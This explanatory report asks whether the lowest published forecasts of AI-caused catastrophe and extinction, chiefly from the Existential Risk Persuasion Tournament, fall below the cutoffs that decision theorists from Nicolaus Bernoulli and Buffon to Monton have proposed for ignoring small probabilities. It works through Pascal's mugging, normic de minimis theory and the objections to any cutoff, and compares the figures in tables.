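# The lowest published estimates of AI catastrophe compared with cutoffs for ignoring small probabilities

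## What is being compared, and how to measure the distance

Forecasters, computer scientists, philosophers and economists have published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large part of humanity or permanently wreck its prospects. These estimates range from small fractions of one per cent to tens of per cent. Decision theory has a separate debate, dating from the early eighteenth century, about how to treat very small probabilities of any kind. Some participants have proposed a cutoff below which a possibility is treated as having probability zero when someone makes a decision. Comparing the lowest estimates with the proposed cutoffs shows whether someone who accepts both such a rule and those estimates could ignore the risk of AI catastrophe altogether.

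An objection to work on AI risk motivates this comparison. Critics say that the case for such work multiplies a minute probability by an enormous stake, and that this is the same faulty reasoning as in the philosophical puzzle called Pascal's mugging. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes people who dismiss all work on existential risk on these grounds. A common reply is that the probabilities are nowhere near small enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public, argues that the objection has little relevance to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". That may be true of the typical claim, but it is less obvious for the lowest ones, and checking it requires a numerical cutoff for "tiny".

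### Pascal's mugging and the cutoff

The puzzle starts from expected value, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses the example of a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of $100, a 30 per cent chance of $300 and a 20 per cent chance of $200, which has an expected value of $50 + $90 + $40, or $180. Decision theorists usually replace dollars with utility, a measure of how good each outcome is. Under the standard theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

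*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue, based on an idea of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that shows where multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs can lead. A mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal extra happy days in exchange for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸). The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

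Pascal's arithmetic is correct, and being more sceptical would not have helped him. If he had put the chance at one in 10³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days. He also can't easily say that the chance is exactly zero. As Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, someone who starts from zero and updates by the usual Bayesian rule must stay at zero, whatever evidence the mugger later shows him.

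A cutoff blocks a different step of the argument. Suppose Pascal ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. He still believes that the chance of a payout is 10⁻¹⁶, but he leaves that outcome out of the calculation. What remains is the near-certainty of losing his wallet, so paying has a value of −1, refusing has a value of 0, and he keeps the wallet. Raising the promise to 10³² days doesn't change his decision, because the prize is no longer part of the calculation.

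Philosophers call this view probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* defends a modern version that treats very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities. Discounting is one remedy among several, and another is to cap the utility of any outcome. Someone who rejects discounting doesn't need a cutoff.

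The size of the stakes connects all this to existential risk. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a calculation by Bostrom, who supposes that future civilisation might support 10⁵² lives and gives that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (Multiplying his inputs gives about 10³⁰ lives, which is even more than he claimed.) When the stakes are that large, almost any probability is enough to make the expected value huge, so the mugger no longer has to claim magical powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. The stranger argues that the brewery also makes vaccines, cannot pay its electricity bill, and might otherwise fail to stop a disease that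 will end humanity.

Kosonen distinguishes two objections that are often both called Pascal's mugging. According to the Low Risks Argument, existential catastrophes are so improbable that people should act as if they will not occur. According to the No Difference Argument, a catastrophe may be quite likely, but the chance that any one person's action prevents it is too small to count. The probability of a catastrophe and the chance that one person prevents it can differ greatly. In one of her examples, the probability of an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000, while a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers it by 1 in 10 billion, which is seven orders of magnitude (10 million times) smaller.

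Published estimates of AI catastrophe bear directly on the Low Risks Argument. They do much less to settle the No Difference Argument, and how much less depends on who is acting. A commenter on the post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* observed that the dispute is usually about what society or the United States should do, rather than about one person's career. If a society can greatly reduce the risk, which the commenter thinks is likely but not certain, then a high baseline risk is enough to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. This seems right, so the comparison is most relevant to governments and least relevant to small donors.

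Even for a government, an estimate above the cutoff shows only that the possibility should be included in the calculation. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* addresses the separate question of how high the probability of AI destroying humanity must be to outweigh the benefits of the technology. The answer depends on costs and on what anyone can do about the risk.

### Three different events

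People who quote a "probability of AI doom" may mean any of several events, and these differ enough to change the result of the comparison.

The most careful forecasts of human extinction caused by AI come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Eighty of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-term questions. Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that the tournament counted any fall of the world population below 5,000 as extinction. This condition is so demanding that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would not meet it. According to an article in Scientific American, more than 800,000 people would still be alive, which is 160 times the limit.

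In the same tournament, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. This is a far lower bar than extinction, but still high by historical standards. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results, notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20 per cent of the world's people but would probably not qualify, because the deaths took decades.

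The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of that potential. If AI systems held power permanently and humans lived on without influence over their future, that could meet the definition even if nobody had died.

Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster must give existential catastrophe at least as high a probability as extinction. But existential catastrophe could be more or less probable than the death of a tenth of humanity, because civilisation might recover fully from the loss of a billion people, and permanent disempowerment might involve no mass death. In the XPT, the median superforecaster estimate for 2100 was 2.13 per cent for AI catastrophe and 0.38 per cent for AI extinction, a nearly sixfold difference.

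A later study widened the event much further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, eleven sceptics about AI risk debated eleven people who were worried about it. The sceptics' forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent. For a broader set of harms over the next thousand years (major declines in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction), their median forecast was 30 per cent, 250 times as high. Both the event and the period changed between the two questions, so one cannot say how much of the difference is due to each. It would be a mistake to quote either figure as "the sceptics' probability" without giving the event and period.

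### Time spans, medians and single answers

A probability of extinction means little without a time period. Kosonen argues, against the Low Risks Argument, that humanity will almost certainly go extinct eventually, so anyone who claims that extinction is too improbable to matter has to specify by when. In the XPT, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million by 2030 and at 0.38 per cent by 2100, which is 3,800 times higher.

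The same fact can be used in the other direction, to make a large risk look small enough to ignore. A risk of 1 in 100 per century, spread evenly, is roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, 1 in 3.7 million per day and 1 in 5.3 billion per minute. Whatever the cutoff, dividing the risk into short enough periods will put each period's risk below it, and a person who ignores each period's risk ignores the whole risk. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives a rough estimate of about 8 in a million for the risk of injury from crossing a British road once without looking. On that figure, someone who did it every day for seventy years would have nearly a one in five chance of injury.

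Kosonen treats this as a serious difficulty for the simplest forms of probability discounting, because it is hard to find a privileged way to divide up outcomes. But she thinks any acceptable solution must not imply that people should ignore a 1 in 10 risk from AI over a century. For comparing published numbers, the least arbitrary approach is probably to use the period each author chose and to state it alongside the estimate. Where an author gives several periods, the estimate for each is a separate comparison.

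A group's median estimate can also hide its lowest answers. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0, 0.0001, 0.4, 5 and 20 per cent. The median is 0.4 per cent and the average is about 5 per cent. If the most worried person moves from 20 to 90 per cent, the average rises to about 19 per cent and the median stays the same. Researchers tend to prefer medians for such questions because a few extreme answers can distort an average. But the median hides extreme answers at both ends. In this example, two of the five people give probabilities low enough to ignore under many proposed cutoffs, and a reader couldn't tell that from the median alone.

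Probability discounting is a rule that a person or institution applies to their own probability. Even if a group's median lies above a cutoff, some members' own probabilities may fall below it, so the median doesn't show that every member should take the risk into account. Low medians, low individual answers, and the share of people who answer zero or nearly zero therefore need to be treated separately.

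### The gap

Estimates and cutoffs both range over many powers of ten, so subtracting one from the other would be uninformative. The useful quantity is their ratio, and its base-10 logarithm turns the ratio into a count of orders of magnitude:

gap = log₁₀(estimate / cutoff)

The XPT superforecasters, for example, put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is 0.0038 and the cutoff is 0.0001, so the estimate is 38 times the cutoff, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude above it (log₁₀ 38 ≈ 1.58). The estimate would have to be 38 times too high for the true risk to equal the cutoff.

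A gap of zero means that the estimate equals the cutoff, and a negative gap means that it falls below the cutoff. The same superforecasters' figure for 2030, one in a million, is a hundredth of Buffon's cutoff, which gives a gap of −2. So when the group, event and cutoff are fixed, the date alone determines whether the risk should be ignored under the rule. Changing the cutoff shifts every gap by the same amount. For example, lowering it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million adds 2 to each gap.

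An answer of exactly 0 is below every possible cutoff. It has no gap, because zero has no logarithm, so we can only count such answers.

### Which estimates count as credible

An estimate counts as credible if a reader can trace it to the person or group that made it, it concerns an event defined well enough to tell at least roughly what would make it come true, and it has either stated reasoning or a forecasting record behind it. If any number from any source qualified, the lowest estimate would be zero and the comparison would be pointless.

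The last condition is the loosest, and meeting it does not show that an estimate is accurate. Superforecasters have a good record, but mainly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions, and Hadshar warns that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to AI or to distant dates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, also acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. Stated reasoning does not guarantee accuracy either, but it lets others see which assumption makes the number small. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that long observation and statistical models could support even a one in a trillion figure for asteroids, whereas a number that somebody has more or less made up may be wrong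 by many orders of magnitude.

This report never excludes an estimate for being low. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) requires confidence in a lower bound on a risk's probability before large expected-value figures sway anyone. For AI, the lowest published estimates are the closest available thing to such a bound, though the true probability could be lower still. Excluding the smallest of them as unreasonable would guarantee a comfortable gap between the remaining estimates and the cutoffs. An estimate of one in ten million therefore qualifies if an economist defends it for a stated event by a stated date. An offhand remark that the risk is "basically zero" does not qualify, because it gives no event or date, and neither does an equally vague remark that doom is nearly certain.

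## The cutoffs that have been proposed

Most people who recommend ignoring small probabilities never say how small a probability must be to ignore it. The few cutoffs that have been named range from 1 in 32, which comes from Nicolaus Bernoulli's reasoning about a coin game, to 1 in 2 quadrillion, which comes from the philosopher Bradley Monton. The values in between come mostly from eighteenth-century writers who looked at mortality tables. The cutoffs are hard to compare because they apply to different things, such as the risk of dying today or the result of a single bet.

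### Bernoulli's coin game

*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013) translates the letters that started the debate. In 1714 Bernoulli told the French mathematician Montmort that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when the possible gain is large. He gave no numerical cutoff then, but came closer to one in 1728, in an exchange with the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer.

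They were discussing a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 coins on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds half a coin to the expected value (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4), and there is no largest prize, so the expected value is infinite. Yet both men agreed that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

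Cramer thought this was because extra money eventually stops mattering. If any sum above 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) gives no more pleasure than 2²⁴, the game is worth only 13 coins. Bernoulli replied that ordinary people turn the game down because they are practically certain to lose, and that they don't think about millions at all.

He then worked backwards from the refusal. A person who won't pay 20 coins must be treating every prize above 20 as impossible. Those prizes are 32, 64, 128 and so on, and their probabilities (1/64, 1/128, 1/256, ...) add up to 1/32. So this person treats a probability of 1/32 as zero and a probability of 31/32 as certainty. If the person ignores every prize with a probability of 1/32 or less, four prizes remain, each contributing half a coin, and the game is worth 2 coins to them.

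In the same letter, Bernoulli said that the limit was impossible to determine, and he did not offer 1 in 32 as a general rule. He saw no more reason to count a chance of 1 in 100 as zero than a chance of 1 in 99. Cramer agreed and used this difficulty to argue against Bernoulli. He wrote that he could at least ask himself how much money would satisfy him, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

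Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, tested Bernoulli's conjecture in the laboratory by varying the length of the game, and found support for the idea that people neglect improbable events. The evidence comes from a game for money, and few of the players would ignore a 1 in 32 chance of being killed. It also doesn't show that people are right to neglect improbable events.

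### Buffon, Condorcet and the risk of dying today

Buffon proposed in 1777 that any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero in every game, bet and danger. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates the essay in which he made the argument. He reasoned that nothing affects people more than the fear of death, so if a certain chance of death leaves a sensible person unmoved, the same chance of anything else should too. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. Healthy men of that age don't worry about dying that day, so Buffon took their chance of dying as his cutoff and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

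Buffon meant his cutoff to cover hopes as well as fears. On this view, a man who buys one ticket in a lottery with a single prize and 10,000 blanks has no reason to hope. If the man insisted on buying a ticket every day, Buffon suggested betting him at even odds that he would die before he won.

Buffon saw that people sometimes do act as if they might die today. For example, someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend makes a written note of it at once. Buffon answered that the person does so out of honesty and for the friend's peace of mind, not from fear of death. This isn't very convincing, because the note can only reassure the friend if sudden death is a possibility worth guarding against.

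Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli made a different objection in a letter of 1762. Mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death. A healthy man's risk is lower than the average, so Bernoulli put the probability that people really ignore closer to 1 in 100,000. Buffon admitted that the tables mix the sick with the healthy, but he thought it hardly necessary to go as far as 1 in 100,000 and said that the change would not affect his main conclusions. That was probably true for Buffon, who was writing largely about gambling, but a factor of ten matters more when an estimate is close to the cutoff.

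The larger problem is that Buffon's number is a risk per day. The same man of 56 had about a 3.5 per cent chance of dying within the year, which he would have been foolish to treat as zero. Buffon extended his cutoff from a daily risk of death to events of every kind without saying what period their probabilities should cover.

The Marquis de Condorcet, another French mathematician of the period, proposed a cutoff of 1 in 144,768. He took the chance that a man of 47 dies within 24 hours and subtracted the chance that a man of 37 does. He thought no one would worry about a difference that small. Buffon also used the risk of dying within a day, but his cutoff is the total risk rather than an added risk.

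The same distinction separates the Low Risks Argument from the No Difference Argument. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices about large risks, such as whether to vote, usually involve small differences in probability but no small probabilities. A person who applies a cutoff to outcomes then has nothing to discard, because every outcome is reasonably likely.

When someone applies a cutoff to the difference an action makes to a probability, the exact cutoff can determine whether they ignore that difference. A *Summary* of Kosonen's chapter on the far future gives what it describes as a conservative estimate, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. That minimum is a tenth of Buffon's cutoff but slightly more than Condorcet's, so someone using Buffon's cutoff would ignore a reduction of that size,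 while someone using Condorcet's would not.

### One in a million and below

The twentieth-century French mathematician Émile Borel is usually credited with a sliding scale of probabilities small enough to ignore. The cutoff is one in a million for human affairs, which is also a customary figure in risk regulation, and far lower for physical events. It isn't obvious where human extinction belongs on this scale. Extinction would clearly be a human affair, but a cutoff suited to one person's daily life may be much too high for a decision on behalf of the whole species.

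Seat belts come up often in discussions of risks around this size, because most people think it sensible to wear one. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that a driver who wears one on a 500-mile trip may be following a general habit that protects her against a lifetime risk of dying in a crash, about 1 in 100, rather than weighing the risk of that trip. If so, her behaviour shows little about whether she would ignore a one-in-a-million chance that came up only once.

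Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶) is about two billion times smaller than one in a million. It is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row. Kosonen reports that Monton regards the cutoff as "subjective within reason", with no single correct value for everybody. It applies to any possibility in a decision and isn't tied to a fixed period. Monton's purpose helps explain why his cutoff is so low. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* argues that maximising expected utility can make people very likely to end up needlessly poor and near death. Such cases often involve chances far smaller than any that Buffon considered.

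Even so, Monton's cutoff only just rules out paying Pascal's mugger. Pascal put the mugger's chance of telling the truth at one in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of the cutoff. If he had said one in a quadrillion, the cutoff would not have let him ignore it, and a large enough promise would still have obliged him to hand over his wallet. Kosonen argues more generally that no cutoff rules out all and only the objectionable choices, since a probability just above the line seems to deserve no more weight than one just below it. She allows that a vague cutoff might reduce the problem somewhat.

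*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on through 50,000 trades. Each trade looks attractive, but together they leave the person with less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

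Suppose this person adopts Buffon's cutoff and values every extra year equally. She accepts the first 9,205 trades, which leaves her with a chance of just over 1 in 10,000 of an unimaginably long life. She then refuses the next one, although it would multiply the prize by ten and reduce her chance by only a thousandth. With Monton's cutoff, she would continue past the 35,000th trade. In both cases, the trade she refuses has the same terms as the one before. Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is general, because any theory must sometimes recommend giving up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something vastly better, or permit refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

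The choice of cutoff is partly arbitrary, and some people who sympathise with discounting small probabilities accept that. Hey and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who was willing to treat extremely improbable events as impossible but thought there would usually be no good theoretical reason to specify a probability as 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰.

### Ignoring what is abnormal

One alternative is to stop using probability to decide what to ignore. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, begins with the ordinary cutoff, which lets a decision-maker ignore risks that are small enough. These are called *de minimis* risks, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The decision-maker removes them and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Smith thinks this version goes wrong, partly because of the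 problem of how to divide up outcomes.

His alternative, which he calls normic, keeps the calculation but changes which states people may ignore. It assigns each possible state of the world a degree of abnormality (a whole number from zero upwards, or infinity) as well as a probability. The degree measures how much more explanation the state's occurrence would require than its absence. A person may ignore states whose abnormality exceeds some limit, whatever their probability.

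An example about radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, shows the difference. If a builder knows only that such materials release very little radon on average, high levels in her batch would be unlikely but would need no special explanation, since some batches are bound to be worse than others. She should therefore take the possibility into account. If a laboratory has thoroughly tested the batch and cleared it, high levels would need an explanation, such as a faulty instrument or a mix-up of samples, so she may ignore the possibility.

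To dismiss AI catastrophe on these grounds, someone would need to show that, given what people now know, it would need far more explanation than its absence. A low forecast based on general rates would not be enough, however many superforecasters agreed on it, because it would resemble the builder's knowledge of average radon levels. Reliable tests showing that AI systems lack the ability to cause such harm would be better evidence, more like the laboratory's clearance. A sceptic might answer that human extinction has never happened and would obviously need a lot of explaining. That seems a fair point about extinction in general, but it is weaker once somebody has described how it could plausibly happen. Smith doesn't specify the limit, so his theory doesn't settle the argument.

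It would also give the sceptic less support than he might want, because Smith says that people may either ignore abnormal possibilities or count them and maximise expected utility in the standard way. On this view, a government that planned for an AI catastrophe would be acting rationally even if the catastrophe were highly abnormal.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek defends the related view that people may ignore outlandish possibilities. He compares two people who ask for his pocket change. One is a shifty man who offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, and the other is a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. Only the first asks him to believe in magic. A critic of AI risk who took this line would need to say which step on the way to catastrophe is outlandish, not just that the whole story sounds like science fiction.

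### Cutoffs that vary with the person or the context

On Monton's view, each person has their own cutoff, so anyone who wants to dismiss AI catastrophe needs to know both how probable they think it is and the probability below which they ignore other risks. The danger is that they will choose the cutoff after looking at their probability for AI catastrophe. Someone who dismisses a 1 in 10,000 risk from AI because it is "tiny" ought to be equally relaxed about a 1 in 10,000 chance that an operation will kill their child. If they aren't, the size of the AI risk is probably not their real reason for dismissing it.

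Other versions set the cutoff according to context. Some risk managers look at the background level of comparable risks that people already live with and ignore any new risk well below it. For AI extinction, the comparable risk would be extinction from other causes, so this method also needs an estimate of that risk, which is hardly easier to get. The method also has the odd consequence that people in a world with more nuclear weapons, and therefore a higher background risk, could ignore a larger risk from AI.

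Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* ties rounding down small probabilities to how precisely a person knows them. Someone who cannot tell a one-in-a-billion chance from zero has little reason to base a plan on the difference. But to dismiss AI catastrophe on these grounds, a person would need to know how far wrong their estimate could be. If their best guess is one in a million but they cannot rule out one in a thousand, the imprecision is a reason to be cautious about both the low figure and the risk.

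None of these adjustments removes the logical difficulty. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. According to Cibinel, letting the cutoff change with the context doesn't help, because one of the two problems comes back.

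### The case against any cutoff

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, reject cutoffs altogether. They argue that anyone who adopts one will either ignore risks that nobody should ignore, including the sure death of a person, or need more information and greater reasoning ability than ordinary people have.

One of Kosonen's examples shows how a cutoff can lead someone to ignore a very likely death. Someone fires a gun into the air over a celebrating crowd. The falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but very likely to hit somebody. If the shooter considers each person separately, every risk is small enough to ignore, and he sees no reason not to fire. He can avoid this by adding the risks together, but in more complicated cases he would need to know everyone he might affect and how all the risks combine.

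The simplest form of this problem doesn't arise for AI extinction, which would kill everybody at once. Each person's risk is the same as the risk of the event, so there are no separate risks to add up across people. But the problem does arise when many actors each have a small effect on the total risk. Kosonen describes an asteroid on course for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. A hundred AI developers could likewise each ignore their own small share of a large total risk.

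Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three more objections to Smith's normic theory, which Smith tries to answer in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The first applies to every kind of cutoff. Suppose that one action is worth 1 in each of three possible states, and another is worth 1 in two of them and −1 in the third. The first action is clearly better, since it can't do worse and might do better. But someone who ignores the third state must regard the two as equal. Similarly, a government that ignored AI catastrophe would see no reason to take even a free precaution against it.

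Smith is half inclined to accept this, because he takes ignoring a state to mean giving its outcomes no weight. He also suggests breaking ties by calculating ordinary expected utility with every state included, which he says guarantees that nobody will choose an action that another one beats in this way. Kosonen doubts that tie-breaking is enough for cutoffs based on probability, which she thinks still go wrong in more complicated cases. If tie-breaking works, the government would take the free precaution. It would still refuse one that cost a dollar and had no other benefit, because there would be no tie to break.

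Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that the normic theory lets people ignore dangers they could easily deal with, such as treatable diseases. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite may book a holiday without considering that he might have Lyme disease. If he then finds a bite, his having the disease would need much less explanation, and he may have to take the possibility seriously. This is a reasonable answer for Smith's theory, but a defender of Buffon or Monton can't use it unchanged, because their cutoffs don't depend on how much explanation an event would need.

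The last objection, about severity, bears most directly on AI. Lundgren and Stefánsson think it is clear that "the most extreme risks should not be treated as de minimis". If they are right, no cutoff could apply to human extinction, and the size of the published estimates would not matter. Smith disagrees. He imagines someone choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one of them passes some diplomatic buildings, so there is a tiny chance that she will crash into an envoy's car, derail urgent negotiations and set off a nuclear war. If she has to count that possibility, it may outweigh the prices, the distance and everything else that ought to decide where she shops.

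Smith has the stronger argument, at least about the purpose of a cutoff. People proposed cutoffs because very large stakes can dominate a calculation, so a cutoff that exempted them would be useless in the cases that prompted it. Someone who shares Lundgren and Stefánsson's conviction about extreme risks has a reason to give up cutoffs, but little reason to keep one with an exemption.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes another drawback of excluding a possibility, which is that the person who excludes it stops caring how probable or how bad it is. Someone who had excluded AI catastrophe would be indifferent between a risk of one in ten million and one in ten billion, and between a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and one that killed everybody. She would also refuse to bet on it, however generous the odds.

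### The values side by side

Anyone persuaded by these objections has to count AI catastrophe at whatever probability they think it has. The table below lists the proposed numerical cutoffs from highest to lowest. They span nearly fourteen orders of magnitude, from Nicolaus Bernoulli's figure to Monton's. Bernoulli inferred his figure from a refusal to gamble and never recommended it as a general rule. Without it, the range is about eleven orders of magnitude.

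| Proposer | Cutoff | Base-10 logarithm | Where the number comes from | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1728 | 1 in 32 | −1.5 | Refusal to pay 20 coins for the coin game | One play of a game for money |
| Buffon, 1777 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | Chance that a man of 56 dies within 24 hours | A day's risk of death, extended to any event |
| Daniel Bernoulli, 1762 | 1 in 100,000 | −5 | Buffon's argument, limited to healthy people | A day's risk of death |
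| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | −5.2 | Difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37 | An added risk over one day |
| Borel (as usually credited) | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 | A scale of negligible probabilities, with far smaller values for physical events | Human affairs |
| Monton, 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | −15.3 | Personal judgement, "subjective within reason" | Any possibility in a decision |

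## The lowest group medians

The smallest group median in the main forecasting studies of AI risk is one in a million, the XPT superforecasters' 2022 estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2030. This equals Borel's cutoff for human affairs. They gave much higher estimates for later dates and less severe disasters, and their median for AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 21,000 times as high.

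### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts on some kind of existential risk, but sources disagree about how many there were of each. Hadshar's text gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams, in another post written with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts. Hadshar's own table of results counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions, which fits only Williams's figure. Hadshar's text has therefore almost certainly swapped the two numbers, and the 80 superforecasters mentioned earlier should be 89. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

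Over four stages, participants wrote forecasts with detailed reasons and revised them while working in teams. Each team summarised its members' arguments for higher and lower figures. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons, to encourage participants to persuade one another. Hadshar notes some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether that holds for forecasts about the end of the century.

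Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially persuaded the other. The final medians are therefore probably close to what each group believed at the start. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggest some practical reasons why persuasion mostly failed. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

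About 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, said they had been to an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement regard AI as a leading danger. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a low estimate for AI may partly reflect a general view that the world is hard to destroy.

### What the groups said

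The table gives each group's medians for both events. It also gives the medians for the 20% of each group who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, because those are mostly even lower.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters, best predictors of others (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
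| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | AI experts, best predictors of others (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters, best predictors of others (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts, best predictors of others (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |

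The ratio between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians is largest for the nearest date. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', while their median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times as high. The two groups did about equally well on the short-term questions covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so those results don't show which group is more credible.

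The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, a quarter of their 0.0004 per cent for natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. For extinction by 2100, their median was 0.38 per cent for AI, nearly 90 times their 0.0043 per cent for natural causes. They seem to have thought that eight years was too short for AI to become that dangerous. Citing only their 2030 figure as evidence that AI is harmless leaves out the much higher risk they expected by 2100.

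The lowest medians came from 16 superforecasters who were among the best at predicting other people's views. Their median probability of extinction from AI was 0.002 per cent (1 in 50,000) by 2050, which is below Buffon's cutoff, and 0.088 per cent (about 1 in 1,100) by 2100. If forecasters who do well on this measure, called reciprocal scoring, also tend to be more accurate about the distant future, these medians deserve more weight than those of the whole group.

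There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar suggests that this might be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so in a tournament where most superforecasters gave low figures, a participant who also gave low figures could have scored well just by making that assumption. The subgroups are also small, and a median of five experts can change a good deal when one of them changes their mind.

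### Why the superforecasters' extinction figures were low

The superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. They defined this as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225 per cent for AI extinction by 2100 in the tournament. Assuming AGI, their median for human extinction was 1 per cent by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200. The median for the experts who answered rose from 2 per cent in the tournament to 6 per cent by 2100 and 7 per cent by 2200.

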